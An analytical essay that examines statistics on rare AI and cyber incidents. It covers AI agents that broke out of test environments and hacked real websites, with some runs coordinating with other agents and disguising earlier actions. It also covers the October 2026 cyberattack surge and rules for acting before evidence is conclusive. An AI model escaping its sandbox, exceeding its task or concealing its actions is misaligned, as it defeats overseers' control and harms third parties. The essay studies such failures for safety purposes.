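### Why 6 in 141,006 is not a usable rate

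Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, with a 95% interval from one in 64,000 to one in 11,000 if the runs are independent. The estimate depends far more on which records are counted. Dividing the seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts of the later search gives a rate of one in 69 million. The events are nearly the same, but the second rate is about 3,000 times lower because Anthropic searched many more records in which a breach was unlikely or impossible.

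The 141,006 runs had the same problem on a smaller scale. A breach needed a connection that someone had left open by mistake, and usually also a task that the model could not complete as intended. Most runs presumably had neither. The overall rate is therefore a product:

breaches per run = share of runs with the dangerous situation × chance of a breach in that situation

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to estimate roughly how often a model does harm once it is in the dangerous situation. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. If that figure applied to all the models involved, six breaches would imply that only seven or eight of the 141,006 runs contained the situation. The overall rate would then be tiny because the situation was rare, even though models usually did harm when they met it.

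The frequency of such situations and the rate of harmful action within them can change separately. If testers close every stray connection, the overall rate of harmful runs falls to almost zero, while the 80% rate within those situations stays the same. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time in the same kind of simulation. If people start a million agent runs a day and one in 100,000 leads to a comparable situation, an 80% rate means eight harmful runs a day and a 30% rate means three. If agents then got tasks that made such situations ten times as common, the newer models would cause 30 harmful runs a day, despite being safer. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack and safeguards are switched on.

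A fixed test makes it possible to compare models and measure a fall like the one from 80% to 30%. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, even with only 20 runs per model. A greater worry is that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was a simulation. They might behave better in a real system, or they might wrongly conclude that it is also a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 seems to have done.

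AISI's test gives another estimate of the chance of harm once the situation is present, because AISI had deliberately given every run internet access.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Claude Mythos 5's rate of 21% is about 5,000 times the rate of one in 23,500. The true rate for the five other models together could be as high as 7%, by the rule of three. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't tell how likely they are elsewhere.

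Each run is also only one sample of what a model might do, so a single outcome, good or bad, can be partly luck. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised its target was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. Researchers later restarted the newest model's run from various points, and it carried on with the attack in most of the reruns, so the original good outcome had been partly luck.

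### One cause behind many failures

According to SecurityWeek, the company Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. If four partners had each supplied a quarter of the runs, the chance that four unrelated incidents would all involve the same partner would be 1 in 64.

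Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also broke into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, in circumstances much like those of one Anthropic case. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures for tests with internet access. Because the five incidents at the two developers share a cause, they should probably count as one event in an estimate of how often testing arrangements fail, like the invoice company's ten incidents from one faulty component.

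Impossible tasks are another shared factor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that when a target is offline or a task has no solution, agents often look for another way to finish. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions made the agent believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. That can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent acted the same way even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

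In two of the cases, agents also influenced one another. Earlier accounts of the attack had mentioned only one or two of OpenAI's agents, but METR found that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In AISI's test, later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. Anthropic found no coordination in its four incidents.

Contact between agents undermines the main advantage of a repeated test, because 1,000 runs are no longer 1,000 separate trials. If n runs fall into groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the runs contain about as much information as

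n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 runs in groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1,000/10.9, or about 92. A clean result would then limit the failure rate only to about 3%, instead of 0.3%.

Such contact between agents may also be a regime shift in its own right, because it makes breaches more dependent on one another. If agents used to work separately and can now pass on what they learn, one agent's discovery can lead to hundreds of breaches. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but the scale of the Hugging Face breach would be very hard to explain if the 700 agents had acted independently.

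### One-off, known failing or wider problem?

Some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face breach as a one-off, according to Mills. They expect later incidents to be less severe because controls have improved, the test was unusual, and the model was unreleased. There are good reasons for this view. Testers had removed safeguards that ordinary users can't switch off, and experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Anthropic believes its own four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

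But AISI's case involved a different tester and did not depend on an accidental connection. By late October, Trajectory Labs' agents were attempting exploits on Epoch AI's website during tests of publicly available models. The problem therefore extends beyond one partner's mistake and beyond unreleased models, though neither case was as severe as the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI's prediction will be hard to check by counting breaches. Anthropic now uses software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person, and AISI is introducing similar monitoring. Completed breaches should therefore become rarer even if models attempt them just as often. Developers have also added tests aimed at this behaviour, which will produce more findings. A comparison of figures from before and after August 2026 should therefore count all attempts, including blocked ones, and use only tests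 that exist in both periods.

Anthropic considers its incidents to be known failings with worse consequences. The failings are biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier reports on its models. When it tested its production models from the Claude 4 series onwards, it found that biased reasoning had generally become less common, although Claude Mythos 5 did unusually badly.

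On this account, the tendency to misbehave did not grow, but capable models could do more damage when they misbehaved. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a model that gave up after an hour would have done less damage. In the terms used for the invoice company, this would be a shift in severity rather than in rate.

Anthropic is assessing its own models, however, and its view has changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that it blamed the test set-up more than the models' behaviour. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. It left the AISI case out of the September assessment, planning to study it separately. That case also involved Claude Mythos 5 and included behaviour that Anthropic had not found in its own incidents, such as working with other agents and trying to make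 earlier actions look harmless. AISI called what it saw "possible, sustained, and new". The conclusion that nothing new had appeared therefore applies only to the four incidents Anthropic assessed.

The evidence for a wider problem comes mainly from Mills, whose sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of troubling behaviour. The episodes include failed and successful attempts to get around safeguards, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the tests. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

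Whether tens of thousands of episodes is a lot depends on the number of runs, which Mills's sources put at hundreds of thousands or more for Anthropic and other companies. If there were 30,000 episodes in two million runs, the rate would be 1.5%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5's rate in the tests it could not solve without escaping. With 300,000 runs, it would be 10%. There is also no earlier total to compare with, because nobody had searched so widely before. The episodes are good evidence that misbehaviour in tests is common and affects more than one developer, but they can't show that it is increasing.

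Running older models through the simulated versions of the summer's incidents would help decide between these readings. If models from 2025 take the harmful action as often as Claude Mythos 5 did, the tendency is old, and wider testing or greater capability revealed it. If they are capable of the action but attempt it much less often, the tendency has grown. If they can't reach the decision point, their low rate shows only that they were less capable, and testers would have to start them at the point where the later models continued.

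## Misuse reports and the cyberattack wave of October 2026

Evidence of how often people set out to do harm with AI models comes from developers' misuse reports and security companies' counts of attacks, since fixed tests can only show what a model does when testers put it in a tempting situation. Many of the counts rose steeply in October 2026. By the 27th, people in online forums were calling the month "Black October", according to The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026).

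### What misuse reports can establish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish case studies of people they caught using their models to do harm. Each one usually describes the user, the aim, how much the model helped and what the company did in response. The case studies cover only misuse that the company detected and chose to publish, so a longer list may reflect better detection rather than more misuse.

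A single well-documented case can prove that a type of misuse exists. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude against about thirty organisations, and the model did 80–90% of the work. In the same month, Google described malicious software that queries a language model while it runs. But these reports can't show that such attacks are becoming more common, because nobody knows how many earlier ones went undetected.

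The totals in developers' misuse reports are also hard to interpret. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024, or about two a month. To estimate the rate of misuse from this total, outsiders would need to know how much use OpenAI examined and what share of the misuse it caught. Developers, like journalists, may also stop reporting a kind of misuse once it becomes routine.

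A developer could measure the trend by running the same detector over random samples of conversations from two dates. If it flagged 40 in a million from August 2025 and 60 in a million from August 2026, better detection could not explain the difference. But a detector built from recent cases might miss older styles of misuse, which would exaggerate the rise.

Anthropic's latest report covers activity only up to August 2026, so evidence on the October wave has to come from elsewhere.

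### The security companies' figures

Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to attacks, make technology or sell insurance. These are the figures it gives:

| Company | What it counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Five times as many |
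| Sygnia | Attacks in October | Three times October 2025 |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Three times as many |
| Cisco | Incidents in October | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents in October | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases in October | Up by about two thirds on a year earlier or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Incidents in October | Up 60% on a year earlier |
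| Rapid7 | Incidents in October | Up 41% on a year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents in October | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents in October | Flat on a year earlier |

Ten of these companies compared October with a year earlier or a similar period, and their median rise was about 64%. The median gives every company the same weight, whatever its size. If one company went from 20 incidents to 60 while another stayed at 2,000, their combined total would rise by 2%.

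A comparison with the previous year can't show when the rise happened. Steady growth of 4.2% a month adds up to 64% over a year, without any jump in October. Rapid7 described its own 41% figure as the result of a year-long climb. Cisco's figure is better evidence of a jump because it compares October with the rest of 2026. Growth of 4.2% a month would have put October only about 20% above the year's average. Incidents would have had to grow by about 20% every month to put October at twice the average.

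Requests for help can grow much faster than attacks. If 100 victims each call one company in a normal month, and 150 victims each call two in October because the first is full, requests triple from 100 to 300 while the number of victims rises by half. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June, so many victims probably did call more than one company. Some of Wiz's callers may also have had no breach and wanted reassurance after reading the news, a form of stimulated reporting. Repeat calls are less likely to have inflated GuidePoint's figure, since its callers were regular customers.

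The count of incidents that a company handles can be too low for the same reason. A company with no free staff can't record more cases, however many victims there are.

None of the figures in the survey are adjusted for growth in the number of customers, which would raise a company's count even if the rate per customer stayed the same.

### Hackmageddon's 438 incidents

Paolo Passeri keeps a public list of cyberattacks on his website, Hackmageddon. *Q3 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (2026) gives 588 attacks for the third quarter. *August 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (2026) gives 218 and *September 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (2026) gives 182, which leaves 188 for July. *October 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (2026) gives 438, more than double the count for any of those three months.

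If incidents had occurred at a constant daily rate from July to October, about 259 of the 1,026 would have fallen in October. The actual count is 12.9 standard deviations higher under the Poisson formula. That gap would be unremarkable only if the variance were about 43 times the Poisson value, as if attacks normally arrived in batches of around 43. The variance across the three earlier months was only about twice the Poisson value, though an estimate from three months is uncertain.

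Chance therefore didn't produce the 438, but a change in recording might have produced much of it. The breakdown of the two months is odd:

| | September | October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 182 | 438 | +141% |
| Motive: crime | 136 | 193 | +42% |
| Motive: espionage | 35 | 27 | −23% |
| Motive: other or undetermined | 13 | 218 | 17-fold |
| Technique: malware | 54 | 71 | +31% |
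| Entry through a system exposed to the internet | 54 | 98 | +81% |

Incidents with another motive or an unknown one account for about four fifths of the increase. In September, nearly every incident had a known motive. There are other signs of a change in method. September's list has 184 motives for 182 incidents, so some incidents had more than one, while October's has 438 for 438. The site published half-month lists in August, such as *16-31 August 2026 Cyber Attacks Timeline* (2026), but had a live monthly dashboard by *October 2026 Cyber Attacks Timeline* (2026). Passeri may have started to include thinly documented incidents that he would previously have left out.

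The difference may instead reflect incomplete investigation, since one person has less time for each attack in a month with twice as many, and victims may not yet know who attacked them. A shorter wait can't explain much of the difference, though, because Passeri published October's statistics five days after the month ended and September's after seven.

Crime on Hackmageddon's list rose by between a quarter and 170% in October. About 453 of the third quarter's incidents were crimes, or 4.9 a day. October had at least 193, or 6.2 a day, which is 26% more. If every October incident except the espionage cases was a crime, there were 411, or 2.7 times the third-quarter daily rate. The low end is only about two standard deviations above the third-quarter rate after accounting for the extra variance. Narrowing the range from this list would require Passeri to apply October's rules to September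 as well.

### Attempts per organisation

The security company Check Point publishes a rate, the average number of attempted attacks per organisation per week. *Ransomware attacks double as cyberthreats continue to rise* (Gibson, 2026) gives the rate for July, and *August cyberthreats surge as ransomware nearly doubles* (Gibson, 2026) gives it for August. The September rate comes from *Check Point* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026), and the October rate from *Risky GenAI use and ransomware see a rise in cyberattacks* (Gibson, 2026).

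| 2026 | Attempts per organisation per week | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July | 2,336 | +16% |
| August | 2,422 | +22% |
| September | 2,803 | +48% |
| October | 2,550 | +32% |

On this measure, October was worse than the previous October but 9% better than September. Attempts rose during 2026 but peaked before Black October.

Many of these attempts are automated scans for weaknesses, as Andrew Burger of Blue Lantern Security points out in Stevenson's *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (2026). Scans can fall while successful attacks rise. If incidents rose by 64% over the year and attempts by 32%, incidents per attempt rose by about 24%. This figure is rough because the two numbers come from different groups of customers, but one would expect a higher success rate if attackers' tools had improved or a serious new flaw had appeared.

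Netzwoche's *Cyberangriffe auf Schweizer Unternehmen steigen im Oktober um 49 Prozent* (2026) reports that attacks on Swiss companies rose 49% from the previous October but remained below the European average.

### Ransoms, insurance and breach reports

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files or steal data and demand payment. Many gangs publish the names of victims who refuse. The insurer Travelers counted 7,561 names in the first nine months of 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier (Stevenson). Check Point counted 2,830 in the third quarter, a record (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). October set another record for publicly reported ransomware attacks, according to Netzwoche.

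But fewer victims are paying, and that alone would make the lists longer. If 1,000 companies are attacked and 40% pay, about 600 names appear. If only 16% pay the next year, 840 appear, which is 40% more from the same number of attacks. But if fewer than about 29% of victims paid in the first year, the fall in payments can't explain the whole rise, because even a fall to zero would add less than 40% to the number of names.

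The names also come from criminals, who may exaggerate. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2025) logged 684 attacks for October 2025, only 47 of them confirmed. Cyble's *October 2025 Attacks Soar 30% as New Groups Redefine the Cyber Battlefield* (2025) counted 623, so an analyst who took October 2025 from one company and October 2026 from the other could create or hide a change of about 10%. Cyble's total was more than 30% above September 2025 and the second-highest on its record. Check Point's *Global Cyber Attacks Surge in October 2025 Amid Explosive Ransomware Growth* also reported a surge that month. A 30% jump in one month is therefore not unusual for ransomware, and October 2025 is a high baseline for showing a further rise.

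By contrast, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US nonprofit, found 5,429 official breach reports in the first half of 2026, which Stevenson gives as 16% fewer than a year earlier. After grouping the reports by event, it counted 1,969 breaches, about 10% fewer. The reports come from the federal health department and the 21 states that publish theirs. Because the figures end in June, they are evidence against a steep rise early in the year but not against one in October.

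Insurers know how many policies they have sold, so claims per policy would be a true rate. The total paid out is much less useful. Milad Morgan of Atlas Risk Partners told Stevenson that the total can grow because losses are larger, the mix of customers has changed or more businesses have bought cover.

A single event can distort severity data just as easily. On 29 October, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, four times the $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit, another exchange, in February 2025. With a tail index of 1, a quarter of thefts at least as large as Bybit's would reach $6 billion, so the size of the Binance theft is weak evidence of a change. The number of people affected by a breach can be even less reliable. One attack, on the education platform Canvas, accounted for nearly 80% of the 343 million exposures that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse recorded for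 the first half of the year. The attackers had claimed 275 million, but public filings confirm about 18,400.

The companies that respond to attacks disagree about whether attacks became more severe. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level. Sophos had no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23% more hours, which suggests that the average case took more work.

### How investigators attribute an attack to AI

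The best evidence that an attacker used AI is the AI developer's log, which can show what the attacker asked and when. Investigators on the victim's side usually don't have this log, and no developer has one if the attacker ran the model on their own computer. Without a log, investigators may still find code or messages that look machine-written, or evidence that the attacker moved faster than a person could. These signs are ambiguous, because people edit what models write and ordinary scripts also work at machine speed.

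The definition of "AI-linked" matters as much as the evidence, because the term could cover anything from a criminal using a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email to an AI agent carrying out the whole attack. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gives a very high share. Switzerland has confirmed just five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful, according to EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026). The Swiss cases are good evidence that such attacks happen, but not of how often they succeed, because victims are less likely to notice failed attacks.

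Publicity can also change how investigators label attacks. Suppose AI takes part in 40 of every 100 attacks, and investigators correctly label 80% of those as AI attacks but also mislabel 30% of the rest. They will report 32 + 18 = 50 AI attacks. If news coverage makes them readier to suspect AI, and the two shares rise to 90% and 50%, they will report 36 + 30 = 66. Reported AI attacks would rise by 32% even though attackers had not changed what they do.

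### Did AI cause the increase?

Knowing exactly what share of attacks is linked to AI wouldn't be enough to answer this question. Most burglars carry phones, but few burglaries happen because of phones. If criminals adopt AI at the same pace as everyone else, the number of AI-assisted attacks will grow while the total stays the same. The security company CrowdStrike recorded an 89% rise in activity by attackers using AI in 2025, which Stevenson reports alongside the 2026 figures, but some of those attackers would have been just as active without AI.

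Experts told Reuters that freely available AI agents have made hackers much more effective. This is plausible and fits the climb in attempts and ransomware during 2026, but it fits a sudden jump less well, since criminals presumably adopted these tools over months. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 was wary of the idea that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders, and EconoTimes concludes that the companies' accounts don't establish AI as the cause.

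The most obvious rival explanation is a newly found flaw in widely used software. In October, researchers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and European governments took sites offline on the 21st. GitLab, a platform for software developers, also needed an urgent fix. As The Daily Dot notes, disclosure of a flaw does not mean that anyone has used it. Hackmageddon's data suggest that PHP was not the main cause. Entries through systems exposed to the internet rose from 54 to 98. Even if PHP accounted for all 44 extra cases, they would make up only 16% of the 274 additional recorded entry points. Many October incidents are poorly documented, so the real share could be higher.

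The AI and PHP explanations also partly overlap, because the researchers used AI to find the flaws. AI could therefore have caused some of the attacks even if no attacker used it. Flaws of this kind may have existed for years, and a burst of discoveries could leave few to find. If there are 1,000 undiscovered serious flaws, nobody writes new ones, and people find 5% of the remainder each year, they will find 50 in the first year. If AI raises the rate to 20%, they will find 200 in the first year, 160 in the second and fewer than 50 in the eighth. Such a rise would last long enough to count as a regime shift for most companies, but it would not be permanent.

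Many attacks can also share one compromised supplier. In Trapnell's *Map shows countries hit by cyberattacks this month* (2026), Thomas Whipp of the consultancy RiskQuilt says that two campaigns account for most of November's map, which covers more than 40 countries. One spread through the software company Optimizely and reached websites in dozens of countries. Hackmageddon's October list has 45 entries for attacks made through a trusted partner. If all 45 came through nine suppliers, they would count as nine events in an estimate of how often attackers break into a supplier.

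### What each explanation accounts for

An extreme draw could explain Sygnia's figure if the company's counts are small. If its count rose from five attacks to 15, a split at least that uneven would have about a 2% chance of occurring at a constant rate, and a 19% chance of occurring at one or more of ten companies. Chance could also explain why Binance's loss came in the same month as the PHP flaws. It does not explain why most of the companies saw a rise at once, unless a few very large campaigns hit all their customers together.

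If exposure is measured by the number of organisations, its growth explains little of the rise in attacks, because that number hardly changes in a month, but if it is measured in hours of AI use by criminals, its growth could explain almost all of the rise. An AI developer might then find that its models were no more dangerous per hour of use, while a bank faced a new risk regime because more people were using those models against it.

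More complete recording probably explains much of Hackmageddon's rise and some of the growth in requests for help. Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress told Trapnell that visibility had changed more than the volume of attacks. His view fits Huntress's flat count, but the two are not independent evidence. Some October news also concerned older events, such as the compromise of update servers for the backup program AOMEI Backupper between April and July. But more complete recording doesn't easily explain why Cisco's own caseload doubled or why Sygnia's staff ran out of time.

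The remaining increase looks real. Attacks almost certainly became more common during 2026, since attempts per organisation, ransomware lists and most companies' caseloads all grew. A further jump in October is likely but was probably smaller than the headline figures, and the flat counts at Sophos and Huntress suggest that it did not affect some kinds of victim. Under the table of predictions for the four explanations, only a change that persists after the publicity fades would point to a regime shift, and one month of data is not enough to establish whether this one will persist.

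### How long the rise would have to last

Hackmageddon's *December 2026 Cyber Attacks Timeline* (2026) appeared on 2 December, before the site had published its November statistics. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Reuters that attacks were "not really ebbing", but several of the experts in Trapnell's article saw nothing unusual in November's volume.

The time needed to tell a new regime from a temporary burst depends on how long bursts usually last. Suppose high counts have a 50% chance of continuing each month in a burst, which then lasts two months on average, and a 95% chance in a new regime. Each further month of high counts multiplies the odds of a new regime by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Starting from even odds at the end of October, five more high months, through March 2027, would raise the probability of a new regime to 96%, while a return to the old level in November would cut it to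 9%. If bursts last four months on average, each high month multiplies the odds by only 1.27, and reaching 96% would take 13 months, until November 2027.

Analysts should decide in advance what counts as a high month and use series whose counting rules stay the same. A government count would help. *October in cyberspace* (2025), from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), reports 1,057 registered incidents in October 2025, including technical failures and scams. Comparing only the break-ins in that series with those in October 2026 and the following months would avoid distortion from press coverage and from changes in security companies' customer lists. Insurers could make the same comparison using claims per 1,000 policies, dated by when the attack happened rather than when the claim was filed.

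To find out whether AI was responsible, investigators could take random samples of attacks from October 2025 and October 2026 and classify them by the same rules, without knowing which year each came from. Suppose total attacks rose from 100 to 160, and the share in which an AI agent did most of the work rose from 30% to 60%. Agent-led attacks would have risen from 30 to 96 while all others fell from 70 to 64, so all the growth would be in agent-led attacks. If the share had stayed at 30%, both kinds would have grown by 60%, and a shared cause, such as newly found software flaws, would be more likely.

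## When to act before the evidence is conclusive

We may not know until some time in 2027 whether October's cyberattacks mark a new regime, and detecting even a doubled rate of rare events can take many years. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

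The case for acting early rests on this delay and on the assumptions that a missed shift may do far more harm than an unnecessary precaution and that some precautions take little effort and are easy to reverse. If all of this is true, people should act at a lower probability of a shift than they would need to conclude that one has happened.

None of these premises holds everywhere. If incidents are frequent, a few months of data may settle the question, and waiting costs little. Some shifts do little damage. Extra logging is cheap and reversible, but switching off a system that a hospital depends on is neither. The rule for weighing these factors is to act if

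p × L > C

where p is the probability of a shift, L is the loss that the measure would avert if the shift is real, and C is the cost of the measure. If L is ten times C, any probability above 10% is enough.

Suppose the invoice company's workload and logging stayed the same in the year when its agents caused eight incidents instead of four. Before that year, its managers saw a 10% chance that the error rate would double. Eight incidents are 4.7 times more likely at the doubled rate than at the old rate, so the chance is now 34%. Suppose also that staff could approve large payments for a year at a cost of $20,000, and that this would avert $200,000 in losses if the rate has doubled. The managers should do it even though the evidence is far from proof, because the expected saving is 34% of $200,000, or $68,000.

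### What a false alarm costs

An organisation that always acts at a probability of exactly 10% will act needlessly nine times for every time it is right. The simple rule assumes that each false alarm costs only C, but interventions can also do harm. If acting without need causes extra harm H, the rule becomes

p × L > C + (1 − p) × H

With L at ten times C and H at twice C, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%.

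False alarms also make people less willing to respond to the next warning. If half of them ignore it, the measure averts only half the loss, and the threshold under the simple rule doubles from 10% to 20%.

The hardest objection to answer is that L is often a guess. If someone claims that a measure would avert a loss 1,000 times its cost, a probability of only 0.1% is enough to justify it, and nobody can show from a short record that the probability is lower. Heavy tails make the problem worse. With a tail index of 0.5, the average loss above a threshold is 19 times the threshold if the worst possible loss is 100 times the threshold, but 199 times if the worst is 10,000 times. An advocate can therefore raise the estimated loss about tenfold by imagining a worst case 100 times larger. Opponents can likewise raise the estimated harm of a restriction by imagining the medical discoveries it might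 prevent.

A partial remedy is to publish the break-even probability, C/L, for the whole plausible range of losses. If that probability runs from 0.1% to 20% and the best estimate of p is 5%, the rule doesn't determine whether to act, and officials should say so.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In February 1976, laboratories found a new flu virus, similar to that of the 1918 pandemic, in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Blood tests showed that the virus had spread among more than 200 recruits, but health officials found no cases in the surrounding communities. Sencer, who was director of the CDC at the time, and Millar, who ran the vaccination programme, describe the events in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006).

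In March, an advisory committee judged a pandemic possible and recommended vaccinating the population. A memo to the health secretary argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. There was also a deadline, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and normally slaughtered the roosters at the end of the season. Once they had done so, they could not resume production for several months. One committee member wanted to stockpile the vaccine rather than give it to people.

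The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks on a budget of $137 million, or about $3 a person. The pandemic never came, but doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* puts the number at 450, or one in 100,000. The syndrome also occurs without vaccination, and the programme was looking for side effects, so epidemiologists had to ask whether closer surveillance explained the cases. Most concluded that there was a real excess. Officials stopped the vaccinations on 16 December, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer. According to Discover, the episode caused a lasting backlash against flu vaccination.

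The outcome alone doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because most justified precautions against an unlikely disaster turn out to be unnecessary. If vaccination could have averted $10 billion in losses from a pandemic, the $137 million was worth spending as long as the probability of a pandemic was above 1.4%. But that calculation leaves out the side effects and the lost trust, and it treats buying the vaccine and injecting it as one decision.

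Only the vaccine purchase had to happen in the spring. The case for injecting people before a second outbreak was that flu might spread faster than people could be vaccinated. The programme's pace supports this, since vaccinating more than 200 million Americans at a rate of 45 million every ten weeks would have taken at least 44 weeks. But the case should have weakened as the virus failed to appear outside Fort Dix. Suppose that in March officials put the chance of a pandemic at 10%, and thought a pandemic virus would have an 80% chance of appearing elsewhere by October. If no such cases had appeared by then, the probability of a pandemic would have fallen to about 2%.

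Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate", but maintain that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. They also concede that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop.

### Acting in stages

Organisations can limit the damage from false alarms by starting with the cheapest useful measure and deciding in advance what would make them go further or stop. Suppose the invoice company has two options for the coming year:

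| Measure | Cost | Loss averted if the error rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve large payments | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Withdraw the agents | $100,000 | $300,000 |

Considered alone, withdrawal is worth its cost at any probability above 33%, so the managers' estimate of 34% just justifies it. But withdrawal costs $80,000 more than the approval step and averts only $100,000 more in losses, so it is the better choice only if the probability is above 80%. The managers should therefore begin with approvals. Officials should likewise have chosen to inject the swine flu vaccine rather than stockpile it only if the extra benefit justified the extra cost.

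The managers can also calculate now which incident counts next year, including payments that staff block, would justify a change of policy. Nine or more incidents would raise the probability that the rate has doubled to at least 83%, and the company should then withdraw the agents. Three or fewer would lower it to 7% or less, and the company should then end the approvals. With four to eight incidents, the company should keep the approvals.

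Fixing these numbers beforehand makes it harder for anyone to inflate the estimated loss after a frightening incident, or to keep a measure in place out of embarrassment. Doing so can't correct a poor estimate of the losses, and the thresholds are useful only if publicity and new reporting rules don't change the incident count.

### Which incidents should trigger a response?

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order:

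| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident, and how certain is this? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this type of incident, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together. |
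| 5. Harm | What type of harm occurred, and was it severe? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries? |

The third criterion does not require any harm to have occurred. It follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents:

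| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | A Chinese state-linked spying campaign that used Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a group of Russian influence campaigns; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert other countries | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its code |
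| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The deepfakes show why assessing incidents one at a time can miss serious harm. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale. If only level 4 triggered a response, none of the 160,000 images that users could make in a day at that pace would qualify. Assessed together under the fourth criterion, they reach level 4 or 5. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it investigated only losses above $10,000 and ignored 5,000 overpayments of $50, which add up to $250,000. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to assess computer failures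 together when they share a root cause.

The test is less convincing as evidence that the framework works. By the scale's written descriptions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored 3 in several, and the scale has no rule for combining categories, so the decision to escalate relied on judgement. Gomez and colleagues also designed the framework, chose the incidents and decided whether the results were right. Ten mostly prominent cases can't show how many false alarms the framework would raise among thousands of ordinary ones.

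The first criterion is also poorly suited to acting on incomplete evidence. The framework excluded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Under the decision rule, an unconfirmed AI role would lower p rather than end the assessment. In this case, though, the police had already stopped the plot, so there was little left to prevent.

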